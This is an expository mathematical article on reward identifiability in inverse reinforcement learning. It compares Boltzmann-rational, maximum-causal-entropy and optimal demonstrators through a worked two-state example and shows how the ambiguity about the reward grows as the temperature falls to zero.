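# How reward identifiability collapses as a Boltzmann demonstrator's temperature goes to zero

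## Inferring a reward from behaviour: the setting and a small example

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it acts. It represents the agent's goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who wants to recover workers' preferences from the jobs they accept, and an engineer who wants to recover a driving objective from records of expert drivers. The agent whose behaviour is observed, here the worker or the driver, is called the demonstrator.

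A demonstrator who makes some mistakes is often more informative than one who makes none. Suppose that someone prefers tea to coffee by an unknown amount. If she never errs, she takes tea every time, and even after a thousand cups an observer knows only the direction of her preference. If she sometimes errs, but less often when an error would lose her more reward, she occasionally takes coffee, and the rate at which she does so measures how strong the preference is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved a general version of this. They constructed decision problems with one situation, two actions and any number of candidate rewards, in which a noisy chooser's choice probabilities identify the true reward, while those of a perfectly rational chooser carry no information about it.

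The effect also appears in less contrived problems. In 20 randomly generated problems with 64 candidate rewards each, Chan and colleagues simulated demonstrators with various defects and ran exact Bayesian inference on their behaviour. With 30 observed steps, every type of defect except one modelled on loss aversion had some setting that made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did. Noisy choice ranked third, behind two kinds of mistaken belief about chance. In a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved so similarly under all four that the observer gained only 0.004 nats of information out of a possible 1.39. The observer gained 0.70 nats when the driver planned three steps ahead. These results assume that the observer has the right model of the demonstrator's errors; with a wrong model, inference sometimes did worse than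 no inference.

So noise helps us infer the reward when the chance of an error depends on how much reward it loses. But as the tea drinker's errors become rarer, her behaviour approaches that of the person who always takes tea. The question is what happens to the information in her errors as she approaches that limit.

### States, actions and gaps

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the demonstrator picks an action a and collects the reward R(s,a), and the world moves to a next state s′ with a probability T(s′|s,a) that depends only on s and a. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. There are finitely many states and actions, and the observer knows everything about the process except R. Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability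 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging over next states turns such a reward into an R(s,a) with the same values, so the simpler form loses nothing in a single fixed environment.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest expected discounted total that any policy can collect from s, and the optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the total from taking a once and acting optimally afterwards:

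Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V*(s′), with V*(s) = max_a Q*(s,a).

Each function appears in the definition of the other, but because γ is below 1 exactly one pair satisfies both equations. The quantity on which almost everything below turns is the gap,

g(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a),

the value that the demonstrator loses by taking a once and then acting optimally. It is zero for a best action and positive for any other. (The literature usually works with the same number under the opposite sign and calls it the optimal advantage.)

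A small example has two states, A and B, moves that always succeed, and γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| A | go | B | 0 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| B | return | A | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | stay | B | 0.5 | 8.6 | 0.4 |

Staying in A forever gives a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. No action has a reward above 1, so this is the maximum and V*(A) = 10. Returning from B to A gives no immediate reward, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in B once and then acting optimally is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. So V*(B) = 9, and the gap of "stay" in B is 9 − 8.6 = 0.4. Going from A to B also gives no immediate reward, so its value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the gap of "go" in A is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9.

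### Three demonstrators

To infer a reward the observer needs a rule that connects rewards with behaviour. Most IRL algorithms assume one of three.

An **optimal demonstrator** takes only best actions:

π(a|s) > 0 only if g(s,a) = 0.

In the example, this demonstrator always stays in A and always returns from B. Where several actions tie for best, any split of probability among them is optimal. The condition applies to every state, including those the demonstrator never reaches.

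A **Boltzmann-rational demonstrator** takes every action with some probability, and takes better actions more often:

π(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q*(s,b)/λ).

The temperature is λ > 0. When λ is large, the choices are close to uniform, and when it is near 0, the demonstrator almost always takes the best action. Many papers write β = 1/λ instead, and some confusingly call β the temperature. Subtracting V*(s) from every Q*(s,a) in the formula doesn't change the choice probabilities, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−g(s,a)/λ) and behaviour depends on the reward only through the gaps. Only the ratio of gap to temperature matters, so doubling every reward and doubling λ produces the same choices. An observer therefore needs to know λ to recover the gaps in units of reward, and the theory usually assumes that λ is known.

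A **maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator** maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus λ times the entropy of its own choices, where entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The best policy for this objective is again exponential:

π(a|s) = exp(Q_λ(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q_λ(s,b)/λ),

where the "soft" value Q_λ satisfies the same equation as Q*, except that λ log Σ_b exp(Q_λ(s′,b)/λ) takes the place of the maximum over actions in the next state.

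A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values each action as if all its later choices would be optimal, and adds noise only when it chooses an action. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator calculates each action's value using the randomness of its later choices and the entropy bonus for that randomness.

The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models can disagree about which action is more likely. At λ = 1, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves A with probability 0.13 and stays in B with probability 0.40. Solving the soft equations for the same payments gives values of about 12.13 for A and 11.64 for B, a gap of 0.49 compared with 1 for the ordinary values. The gap is smaller because the two options in B are nearly equal, so B offers more entropy, which makes up for part of its lower reward. The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator then stays in B with probability 0.51. It slightly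 prefers the action that is worse on reward alone, which a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator never does. The two-state example therefore uses the Boltzmann-rational model. Its formula gives exact probabilities from the gaps 1.9 and 0.4 at every temperature, whereas the soft values change with λ and must be solved again each time.

As for which of the noisy models describes real agents, neither has an overwhelming claim. Skalse and Abate defend the entropy objective with a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections, because a plan that survives mistakes suits someone who makes them. Econometricians arrived at the same model from another direction. In their dynamic discrete choice models the agent makes no errors: it chooses optimally after adding to each option a private random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that, with shocks of the appropriate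 distribution and λ = 1, this agent and the maximum-causal-entropy agent have the same policy, so that no record of states and actions can distinguish them. What looks like noise may be a set of reasons that the observer does not have. (The noisy planners in Chan and colleagues' simulations match neither formula exactly, since they average over noisy choices inside the value calculation as well.)

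### What behaviour can pin down

Someone who sees only behaviour cannot distinguish between two rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by treating a data source as a function from rewards to observable objects, such as policies. Two rewards belong to the same class when the function maps them to the same object. A reward is identifiable up to a class when unlimited data would rule out every reward outside the class but could not distinguish the true reward from the others inside it.

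One family of changes escapes all three demonstrators. Take any function v of the state and set

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

This change to the reward is called shaping. Along any path, each step subtracts the discounted v of the next state and the following step adds it back, so only the v of the starting state remains. Every Q*(s,a) therefore rises by v(s), which is the same for all actions in s, and the gaps between actions do not change. The soft values shift in the same way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied these changes in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* because programmers add bonus rewards to help a system learn, and some well-known bugs arose from bonuses that did not have this form.

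Choosing v(s) = −V*(s) changes the four rewards in the two-state example from 1, 0, 0 and 0.5 to 0, −1.9, 0 and −0.4, so each action's reward is now minus its gap. None of the three kinds of demonstrator would change its behaviour. An observer therefore cannot tell an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step in A from one that never receives a positive reward and is penalised for each suboptimal action.

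For the two noisy demonstrators, a fully known policy determines the reward up to shaping, but an optimal policy leaves much more undetermined. The optimal demonstrator always returns to A if the reward for staying in B is below 0.9, so raising that reward from 0.5 to 0.8 or lowering it to −5 does not change its behaviour. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at λ = 1 stays in B with probability 0.40 when the reward is 0.5, 0.48 when it is 0.8 and 0.003 when it is −5.

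An observer does not see the policy's probabilities directly. From N steps of behaviour, the observer estimates π(a|s) as the number of times the demonstrator took a in s divided by the number of visits to s. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) separate this statistical task from the inverse problem, which is to infer the reward from a known policy. They justify the separation on the grounds that the estimate converges to the true policy as N grows, provided that every state keeps being visited. This condition holds if the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and every state is reachable from every other. It can fail for an optimal demonstrator, because one that starts in A stays there and the observer never learns what it would do in B.

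Convergence in the limit does not guarantee a good estimate from a finite sample, though. At λ = 1, about a quarter of samples of ten visits to A contain no "go". The estimated probability is then zero, and only an infinite gap is consistent with that. Separating the two tasks is mathematically valid, but at low temperature most of the difficulty lies in the task it sets aside, which is estimating the probabilities from limited data.

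### From ill-posed problem to exact answer

Cao and colleagues trace the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost could be recovered from optimal control behaviour, and to economists who estimated utilities from choices in the 1970s. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning and observed that it has no unique solution. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They identified the size of this set, which they called "degeneracy", as the key issue. A reward that is the same everywhere, for example, always belongs to the set because it makes every policy optimal. They proposed choosing the reward in the set that most sharply separates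 the observed policy from its rivals. This heuristic gives a usable answer, but the data do not justify the choice, since the demonstrator's own reward may not separate the policies so sharply.

Researchers began modelling demonstrators as noisy because people are not optimal, and an algorithm that assumes they are has no good way to handle a mistake. Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann-rational model in 2007, and Ziebart developed the causal-entropy model in 2010. The noise also changes what an observer can know in principle about the reward. Machine learning had no exact treatment of this effect until 2021, when Cao and colleagues described all the rewards that fit a given maximum-causal-entropy policy. The result was already known in econometrics, where Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar, who published it for discrete choice models in 2002. Skalse and colleagues later showed that the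 Boltzmann-rational policy leaves the same ambiguity as the maximum-causal-entropy policy, and compared both with the optimal policy.

Later work builds on the 2021 description. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates it for policies that vary over time and narrows the set with assumptions about the structure of the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where changes to the reward in places the demonstrator reaches with probability zero also cannot be detected. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the error in reconstructing one particular member of the set from finite data. The exact description requires a policy that gives every action a positive probability, and therefore a temperature above zero. For the unregularised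 case, λ = 0, Cao and colleagues remark that "very little can be said about the underlying reward".

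## What each kind of demonstrator reveals with unlimited data

An observer with unlimited data from every state knows the policy π exactly. What remains is to find every reward that would produce it. For the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator this takes a few lines of algebra. Let V_λ(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q_λ(s,b)/λ) be the soft value of a state, and let E[v(s′)] be the average of v over the states that can follow action a in state s. The denominator of the policy formula is then exp(V_λ(s)/λ), so

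λ log π(a|s) = Q_λ(s,a) − V_λ(s) = R(s,a) + γE[V_λ(s′)] − V_λ(s).

Moving the value terms to the other side gives

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V_λ(s) − γE[V_λ(s′)].

The observer knows the first term on the right. The soft values are unknown, since they depend on the reward that the observer is looking for, and it turns out that the policy does not restrict them at all. Cao and colleagues proved that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state, the reward

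R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

leads a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator to follow π, and its soft value function is v.

The proof starts from this reward and compares its true soft value function, V, with v. Let h(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Substituting the reward into the equation for the soft values gives

exp(h(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γE[h(s′)]).

The right-hand side is a weighted average over actions. Consider the state where h takes its largest value, h_max. No average of h over next states can exceed h_max, so exp(h_max) ≤ exp(γh_max). Because γ is below 1, h_max must be zero or negative. The same argument in the state where h is smallest shows that its minimum is zero or positive. So h is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the policy formula gives back π.

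Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n(k − 1) in total. This leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n numbers free, which are the n values of v. One of these n degrees of freedom only shifts the reward by a constant, because setting v(s) = c in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every reward.

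The demonstrations do not determine the values v because a choice reflects both the immediate reward of an action and the value of the state it leads to. Someone who studies every evening may enjoy studying or may want to pass an exam. If v is constant, the reward is λ log π(a|s) plus a constant, and a demonstrator who cared only about the next reward would behave identically to a far-sighted one. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly assume a constant v and so treat the demonstrator as short-sighted. Separating the two explanations requires other data, such as the same agent's behaviour under a different discount factor.

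### The gaps of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(−g(s,a)/λ), and the best action has a gap of zero. Dividing by the probability of the most likely action cancels the normalising sum, so

λ log( π(a|s) / max_b π(b|s) ) = −g(s,a).

In the two-state example at λ = 1, the demonstrator leaves A with probability 0.13 and stays with probability 0.87. From this behaviour alone, the observer recovers the gap in A as log(0.13/0.87), which is −1.9. In B the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.60, so the gap is log(0.40/0.60), or about −0.4.

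To get from gaps to rewards, recall that Q*(s,a) equals both V*(s) − g(s,a) and R(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)]. Therefore

R(s,a) = V*(s) − γE[V*(s′)] − g(s,a).

Here too, the optimal values can be anything. If we replace V* with an arbitrary function v and keep the gaps, the resulting reward R has v as its optimal value function. In each state some action has a gap of zero, so the largest value of R(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] over actions is v(s). This means v satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for R, which has only one solution.

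Both noisy models therefore determine the reward up to shaping, as Skalse and colleagues proved, but they do not assign the same rewards to a given policy. The Boltzmann-rational model adds an extra term, −λ log max_b π(b|s), to every reward in state s. For the example policy at λ = 1, this term is 0.14 in state A and 0.51 in state B. No shaping function produces that pair of changes, so an observer of this policy who assumes the wrong model recovers a set of rewards that differ from one another only by shaping but do not include the true reward.

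### The zeros of an optimal demonstrator

Every reward has the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − g(s,a), whoever acts on it, because every reward has an optimal value function and a gap for each action. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour depends on the gaps only through which of them are zero. The rewards with the same optimal actions are therefore all those with

- any function v of the state, and
- any g that is zero on the best actions and positive on all the others.

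This is the optimal-action class. Skalse and colleagues define R′ as having the same optimal actions as R if there is a function ψ of the state for which R′(s,a) + γE[ψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal under R. The gap is the amount by which the left-hand side is less than ψ(s). Since every state has at least one optimal action, ψ must be the optimal value function of R′.

Shaping is the special case in which the gaps do not change. It preserves the optimal policy in every environment, whatever the transitions. Cao and colleagues point out that other changes can also preserve the optimal policy in one particular environment, and the optimal-action class contains all of them.

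One simple reward in the class is 1 for every best action and 0 for every other action. It corresponds to v = 1/(1 − γ) everywhere and a gap of 1 for every mistake, so it fits any optimal policy with a single best action in each state, however unequal the true gaps are. Replacing the 1s with arbitrary positive numbers can change the optimal policy, because a large reward in one state can make it worth going there. Cao and colleagues suggest that any positive numbers would work, but in the two-state example, a reward of 0.1 for staying in A and 10 for returning from B, with 0 for the other two actions, makes it optimal to leave A and return repeatedly.

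So far the observer has known what the demonstrator would do in every state, but trajectories show only the states it visits. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in unvisited states can take almost any value, but not one so high that going there becomes worthwhile. In the two-state example, with the other three rewards unchanged, an observer who knows only that the demonstrator never leaves A can conclude that the reward for staying in B is below 1.11 (or at most 1.11 if ties are possible). When the demonstrator's choice in B is also known, the limit is 0.9. The two noisy demonstrators eventually take every action, so their trajectories leave out only states that no sequence of actions can reach.

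### Ties and the feasible set

The optimal-action class depends on the assumption that the demonstrator takes every action that ties for best, so any action it never takes must be worse. Skalse and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator's choice of policy depends only on the set of best actions. Without this second assumption, a demonstrator could encode the whole reward function in the digits of a tie-breaking probability.

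If the demonstrator may ignore some of its best actions, an action it never takes might be just as good as the one it does take. The possible rewards then form the feasible set, which *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines as the set of rewards under which no single deviation from the observed policy would increase the total reward. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an explicit form. In the notation used here, it is the same formula as before, except that the gaps of actions the demonstrator never takes can be zero as well as positive. The feasible set therefore consists of the optimal-action class, in which the observed actions are exactly the best ones, and the boundary of that class.

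The boundary includes every constant reward, since all gaps are then zero. A constant reward shares one optimal policy with a reward that favours staying in A and another with a reward that favours leaving A, but those two rewards share none with each other. "Could have produced the same policy" therefore does not divide rewards into separate classes, which is a problem for any theory that sorts rewards this way. Skalse and colleagues give this as their reason for assuming that the demonstrator takes all its best actions. They argue that little goes wrong if the assumption is false and the observer only wants a good policy, because the observer may wrongly treat some best actions as inferior but will never treat an inferior action as best.

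Limiting the size of rewards narrows the feasible set only slightly. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, optimal values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no gap can exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in the example. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) uses this bound for the gaps of actions the optimal demonstrator never takes, and tightens it only by adding data from suboptimal demonstrators.

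### A plane and a four-dimensional region

The difference between the noisy and the optimal case is easiest to see in the two-state example, where a reward consists of four numbers and is therefore a point in a four-dimensional space. Write g_A for the gap of "go" in A and g_B for the gap of "stay" in B. As long as staying in A and returning from B are best, the four rewards are

- R(A, stay) = 0.1 v(A)
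- R(A, go) = v(A) − 0.9 v(B) − g_A
- R(B, return) = v(B) − 0.9 v(A)
- R(B, stay) = 0.1 v(B) − g_B.

The original reward has v(A) = 10, v(B) = 9, g_A = 1.9 and g_B = 0.4. These four coordinates describe a reward as completely as the original four numbers do. The first two make up its value part and the last two its gap vector. (The gap vector has an entry for every action, but the entries for the two best actions are zero.)

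A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator fixes g_A at 1.9 and g_B at 0.4 but leaves v(A) and v(B) free, so the possible rewards form a two-dimensional plane. An optimal demonstrator shows only that g_A and g_B are positive, so all four coordinates can vary and the possible rewards fill a four-dimensional region. Five rewards illustrate the difference, each listed in the order A stay, A go, B return, B stay.

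| Reward | v(A), v(B) | g_A, g_B | Same Boltzmann-rational policy as the original? | Same optimal actions? | In the feasible set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0.5 (original) | 10, 9 | 1.9, 0.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, −1.9, 0, −0.4 | 0, 0 | 1.9, 0.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 10, 10 | 1, 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, −5 | 10, 9 | 1.9, 5.9 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | no | no | yes |

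There are infinitely many parallel planes, one for each pair of gaps, and unlimited data from the noisy demonstrator would identify the right one. Data from an optimal demonstrator can distinguish only nine classes, because in each of the two states either one action is best, the other is, or they tie. The plane has the same dimension at every positive temperature. The next sections explain why the region replaces it only at zero.

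In a larger problem the shaping class always has n dimensions. The optimal-action class has all nk dimensions if every state has a single best action, and each additional tied action removes one dimension by fixing another gap at zero. In the unusual case where every action ties in every state, the optimal-action class shrinks to the shaping class, so an optimal demonstrator who takes every best action reveals as much as a noisy one.

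*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the same structure by describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces, since they satisfy linear equations and none can be negative. An optimal policy that takes one action in each state sits at a corner of this solid. The rewards that make this corner optimal can vary along the shaping directions, and the reward for any action with zero frequency can also fall without limit. The entropy bonus keeps every frequency positive, which puts the demonstrator in the interior of the solid, where the rewards can vary only along the shaping directions.

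This description also shows that an observer can identify a noisy demonstrator's reward up to shaping only if no safety constraint limits the demonstrator's behaviour. Such a constraint would add another direction in which the reward can change without changing that behaviour.

### Ordering data sources by ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues use their classes of indistinguishable rewards to compare data sources. Source A is no more ambiguous than source B if any two rewards that produce the same A data also produce the same B data. This holds whenever B's data can be computed from A's. The optimal actions are the most probable ones under a Boltzmann-rational policy, so they can be computed from the policy, which is therefore no more ambiguous than the set of optimal actions. It is in fact strictly less ambiguous, because rewards with the same optimal actions can lead to different Boltzmann-rational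 policies.

A maximum-causal-entropy policy also determines the optimal actions, but its most probable action may be suboptimal, as in B at λ = 1. An observer who knows the model can still recover the reward up to shaping and solve for the optimal actions, which shaping doesn't change.

Skalse and Abate also consider the ranking of all policies by expected total reward, which reveals less about the reward than the noisy policies do but more than the optimal actions do. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same way exactly when they differ by shaping and multiplication by a positive number. These changes preserve the ranking because shaping adds the same amount to every policy's expected total, the average of v over the starting states, and multiplying by a positive number rescales every total equally. A noisy demonstrator therefore reveals the complete ranking, including the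 order of policies that are far from optimal.

An optimal demonstrator usually does not reveal how other policies rank. In the two-state example, a policy that always moves to the other state collects a total of 0 from either starting state. Under the original reward, a policy that never moves collects 10 from A and 5 from B. The two starting states are equally likely, so it averages 7.5 and ranks higher. If the reward for staying in B is −5 instead, it collects 10 from A and −50 from B, so it averages −20 and ranks lower. The optimal policy is the same under both rewards, so demonstrations of it cannot show which ranking is correct.

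Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards can share the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently in every environment except one with a single state and two actions, where knowing the better action is enough to rank every policy by how often it takes that action. In larger environments, an optimal demonstrator reveals the ranking only in special cases, such as when all actions tie everywhere, or when two of three actions tie in an environment with one state. They expect that rewards with the same optimal policies can often rank the remaining policies very differently, but do not calculate how differently.

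The order from least to most ambiguous is the optimal action values Q*, the noisy policies, the ranking of policies, and the optimal actions. Q* determines the reward exactly. The noisy policies lose the value part of the decomposition, and the ranking also loses the common scale of the gaps. The optimal actions show only which gaps are zero. An observer who sees a Boltzmann-rational policy without knowing λ can infer the same things about the reward as one who knows the ranking.

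### Rewards that depend on the next state

A reward that can depend on where an action leads has a further ambiguity that no demonstrator in the same environment can remove. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either case has the same average as a reward of 101 for reaching A and −99 for reaching B, so every Q* and every policy is the same under both. Skalse and colleagues call changes that preserve these averages S′-redistribution. With next-state rewards, the noisy policies determine the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution, and the temperature does not affect the ambiguity from redistribution. This ambiguity matters when the inferred reward is used in another environment. If the probability of reaching A rises to 0.6, the average reward is still 1 in the first case but becomes 21 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the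 new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, redistribution can give the average reward any value.

### Noisy and noiseless comparisons

Noise also helps when people compare trajectories instead of acting. Suppose someone prefers each of two pieces of behaviour with probability proportional to exp(G/λ), where G is its total discounted reward. Skalse and colleagues show that these probabilities determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, leaving no ambiguity from shaping. The proof compares a single step with an empty piece of behaviour, whose total is zero. If the person prefers the step with probability p, its reward is λ log(p/(1 − p)). Without noise, the comparisons reveal only an order. They never determine the scale of the rewards, and how much else they leave open depends on the environment. With one state and two actions whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ, taking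 the first action twice ties with taking the second once, so the comparisons determine the ratio of the rewards but not their scale. In another environment, where the only positive reward comes from leaving the first state and all later rewards are zero, the comparisons show only that this reward is positive. In some environments with random transitions, noiseless comparisons are not even enough to find an optimal policy, because the order of individual outcomes does not show which gambles are worth taking. Skalse and colleagues caution that exact recovery relies heavily on the assumed form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times. It also requires the person to make an unusual judgement, comparing a step with no behaviour at all.

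## How the demonstrator's behaviour changes as the temperature falls

If the reward stays fixed while the temperature falls, both noisy demonstrators approach optimal behaviour, and their errors become rare at a rate that depends on the gaps. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's odds of taking action a rather than a best action are exactly exp(−g(s,a)/λ). With k actions, the normalising sum in the policy formula lies between 1 and k, so

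exp(−g(s,a)/λ)/k ≤ π(a|s) ≤ exp(−g(s,a)/λ).

The probability of an inferior action falls exponentially in the inverse temperature 1/λ, at a rate set by the gap in value between that action and the best one. For a fixed gap, halving the temperature squares the odds of choosing the inferior action over the best one. The table shows the probabilities of the two inferior actions in the two-state example, with the soft equations re-solved at each temperature for the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator.

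| λ | Boltzmann-rational, go in A | Boltzmann-rational, stay in B | Maximum-causal-entropy, go in A | Maximum-causal-entropy, stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.401 | 0.192 | 0.515 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.310 | 0.034 | 0.413 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.119 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.018 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.018 |

Cooling from λ = 1 to λ = 0.1 reduces the probability of staying in B by a factor of about 22 and the probability of leaving A by a factor of about 23 million, even though the gap in A is less than five times the gap in B. At λ = 0.1 the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still makes a mistake on roughly one visit to B in 56, so the same demonstrator can be nearly deterministic in one state and visibly noisy in another.

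### Cooling is the same as scaling up the reward

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator only the ratio of gap to temperature matters, so multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10. The maximum-causal-entropy policy has this property too, although its values change with the temperature. Dividing the soft equation by λ gives

Q_λ(s,a)/λ = R(s,a)/λ + γE[log Σ_b exp(Q_λ(s′,b)/λ)].

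The equation's unknown, Q_λ/λ, determines the policy, and the reward and temperature enter the equation only through R/λ. A demonstrator at λ = 0.1 with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0.5 therefore behaves exactly like one at λ = 1 with rewards 10, 0, 0 and 5. An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a demonstrator cares ten times as much about the outcome or is ten times as careful.

Whether a value of λ is low therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy IRL methods in effect set λ = 1. In such a model, a demonstrator can become near-deterministic only if its rewards grow.

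### How far soft values are from ordinary values

The soft values V_λ approach the ordinary optimal values V* as the temperature falls, and a short argument bounds the difference. The entropy of a choice among k actions lies between 0 and log k. Under any policy, the entropy bonus therefore adds between 0 and λ log k at each step, or between 0 and λ log k/(1−γ) in discounted total. If every policy's total rises by an amount in this range, so does the largest total, and

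0 ≤ V_λ(s) − V*(s) ≤ λ log k/(1−γ).

The upper bound is exact when all actions tie in every state, since the demonstrator can then collect the full bonus without choosing a worse action. Otherwise it can be very loose. In the two-state example at λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.69, but the soft value of B exceeds its ordinary value by only 0.002.

To see what this means for the policy, write h_λ(s) = (V_λ(s) − V*(s))/λ. By the bound, h_λ lies between 0 and log k/(1−γ) at every temperature. The soft action value is Q_λ(s,a) = V*(s) − g(s,a) + λγE[h_λ(s′)], and substituting it into the policy formula gives

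π(a|s) = exp(−g(s,a)/λ + γE[h_λ(s′)] − h_λ(s)).

Only the first term in the exponent grows as λ falls, so the probability of an inferior action is exp(−g(s,a)/λ) times a factor between k^(−1/(1−γ)) and k^(γ/(1−γ)). In the example, these limits are 1/1024 and 512, and the factor for leaving A at λ = 0.1 is about 1.02.

### Published rates

Müller and Cayci's *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies how much reward an agent gives up by maximising reward plus entropy instead of reward alone. Under the older estimate, the loss is at most proportional to λ. This is because the optimal policy can't beat the maximum-causal-entropy policy on the combined objective, so the reward the latter gives up is at most λ times the extra entropy it gains, which is at most λ log k/(1−γ).

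They proved that the loss falls exponentially. If Δ is the smallest positive gap in any state, the loss lies between two multiples of exp(−Δ/λ), up to powers of 1/λ. The lower and upper bounds have the same exponent, so it cannot be improved. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator that starts in B at λ = 0.1, the older estimate allows a loss of up to 0.69, but the actual loss is about 0.007.

Their proof tracks the policy as 1/λ increases from zero, where all actions are equally likely. The logarithm of an action's probability changes at a rate equal to the action's advantage, which is the value of taking it once and then following the current policy, minus the value of following the current policy throughout. Under an optimal policy the advantage is −g(s,a), and by the older estimate the advantage at temperature λ differs from this by at most a multiple of λ. Adding up these differences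 as 1/λ grows produces a term in log(1/λ) in the log-probability, which becomes a power of 1/λ in the probability. The derivation through h_λ above has constants in place of these powers.

The exponential rate depends on using entropy to reward randomness. Müller and Cayci also analysed other bonuses. When the bonus is the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities, the probability of inferior actions falls only in proportion to λ. In a one-step choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 1.9, an agent with this bonus at λ = 0.1 would still take the worse action with probability about 0.05, compared with 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ under the entropy bonus.

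### What happens when actions tie

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes tied best actions equally often at every temperature because their values are equal. As the temperature λ goes to zero, its policy converges to the uniform distribution over the optimal actions in each state.

A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator also considers what each tied action leads to. Since its probabilities sum to 1, h_λ satisfies

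h_λ(s) = log Σ_a exp(−g(s,a)/λ + γE[h_λ(s′)]).

As λ goes to zero the terms for inferior actions vanish, because h_λ stays bounded, and what remains is

h(s) = log Σ_{a optimal} exp(γE[h(s′)]).

This is the soft equation for an agent at λ = 1 that receives no rewards and may take only the demonstrator's optimal actions. Its unique solution h(s) is the largest discounted total of entropy that the demonstrator can collect from s without giving up reward. In the limit, the probability of each optimal action is proportional to exp(γE[h(s′)]), so the demonstrator favours actions that leave it more optimal choices later.

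Suppose two actions tie for optimal. One leads to state C, which has a single optimal action, and the other leads to state D, which has two. The episode ends after the choice made in C or D. Then h(C) = log 1 = 0 and h(D) = log 2. With γ = 0.9, the tied actions have weights 1 and 2^0.9 ≈ 1.87, so their limiting probabilities are 0.35 and 0.65. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would take each action half the time.

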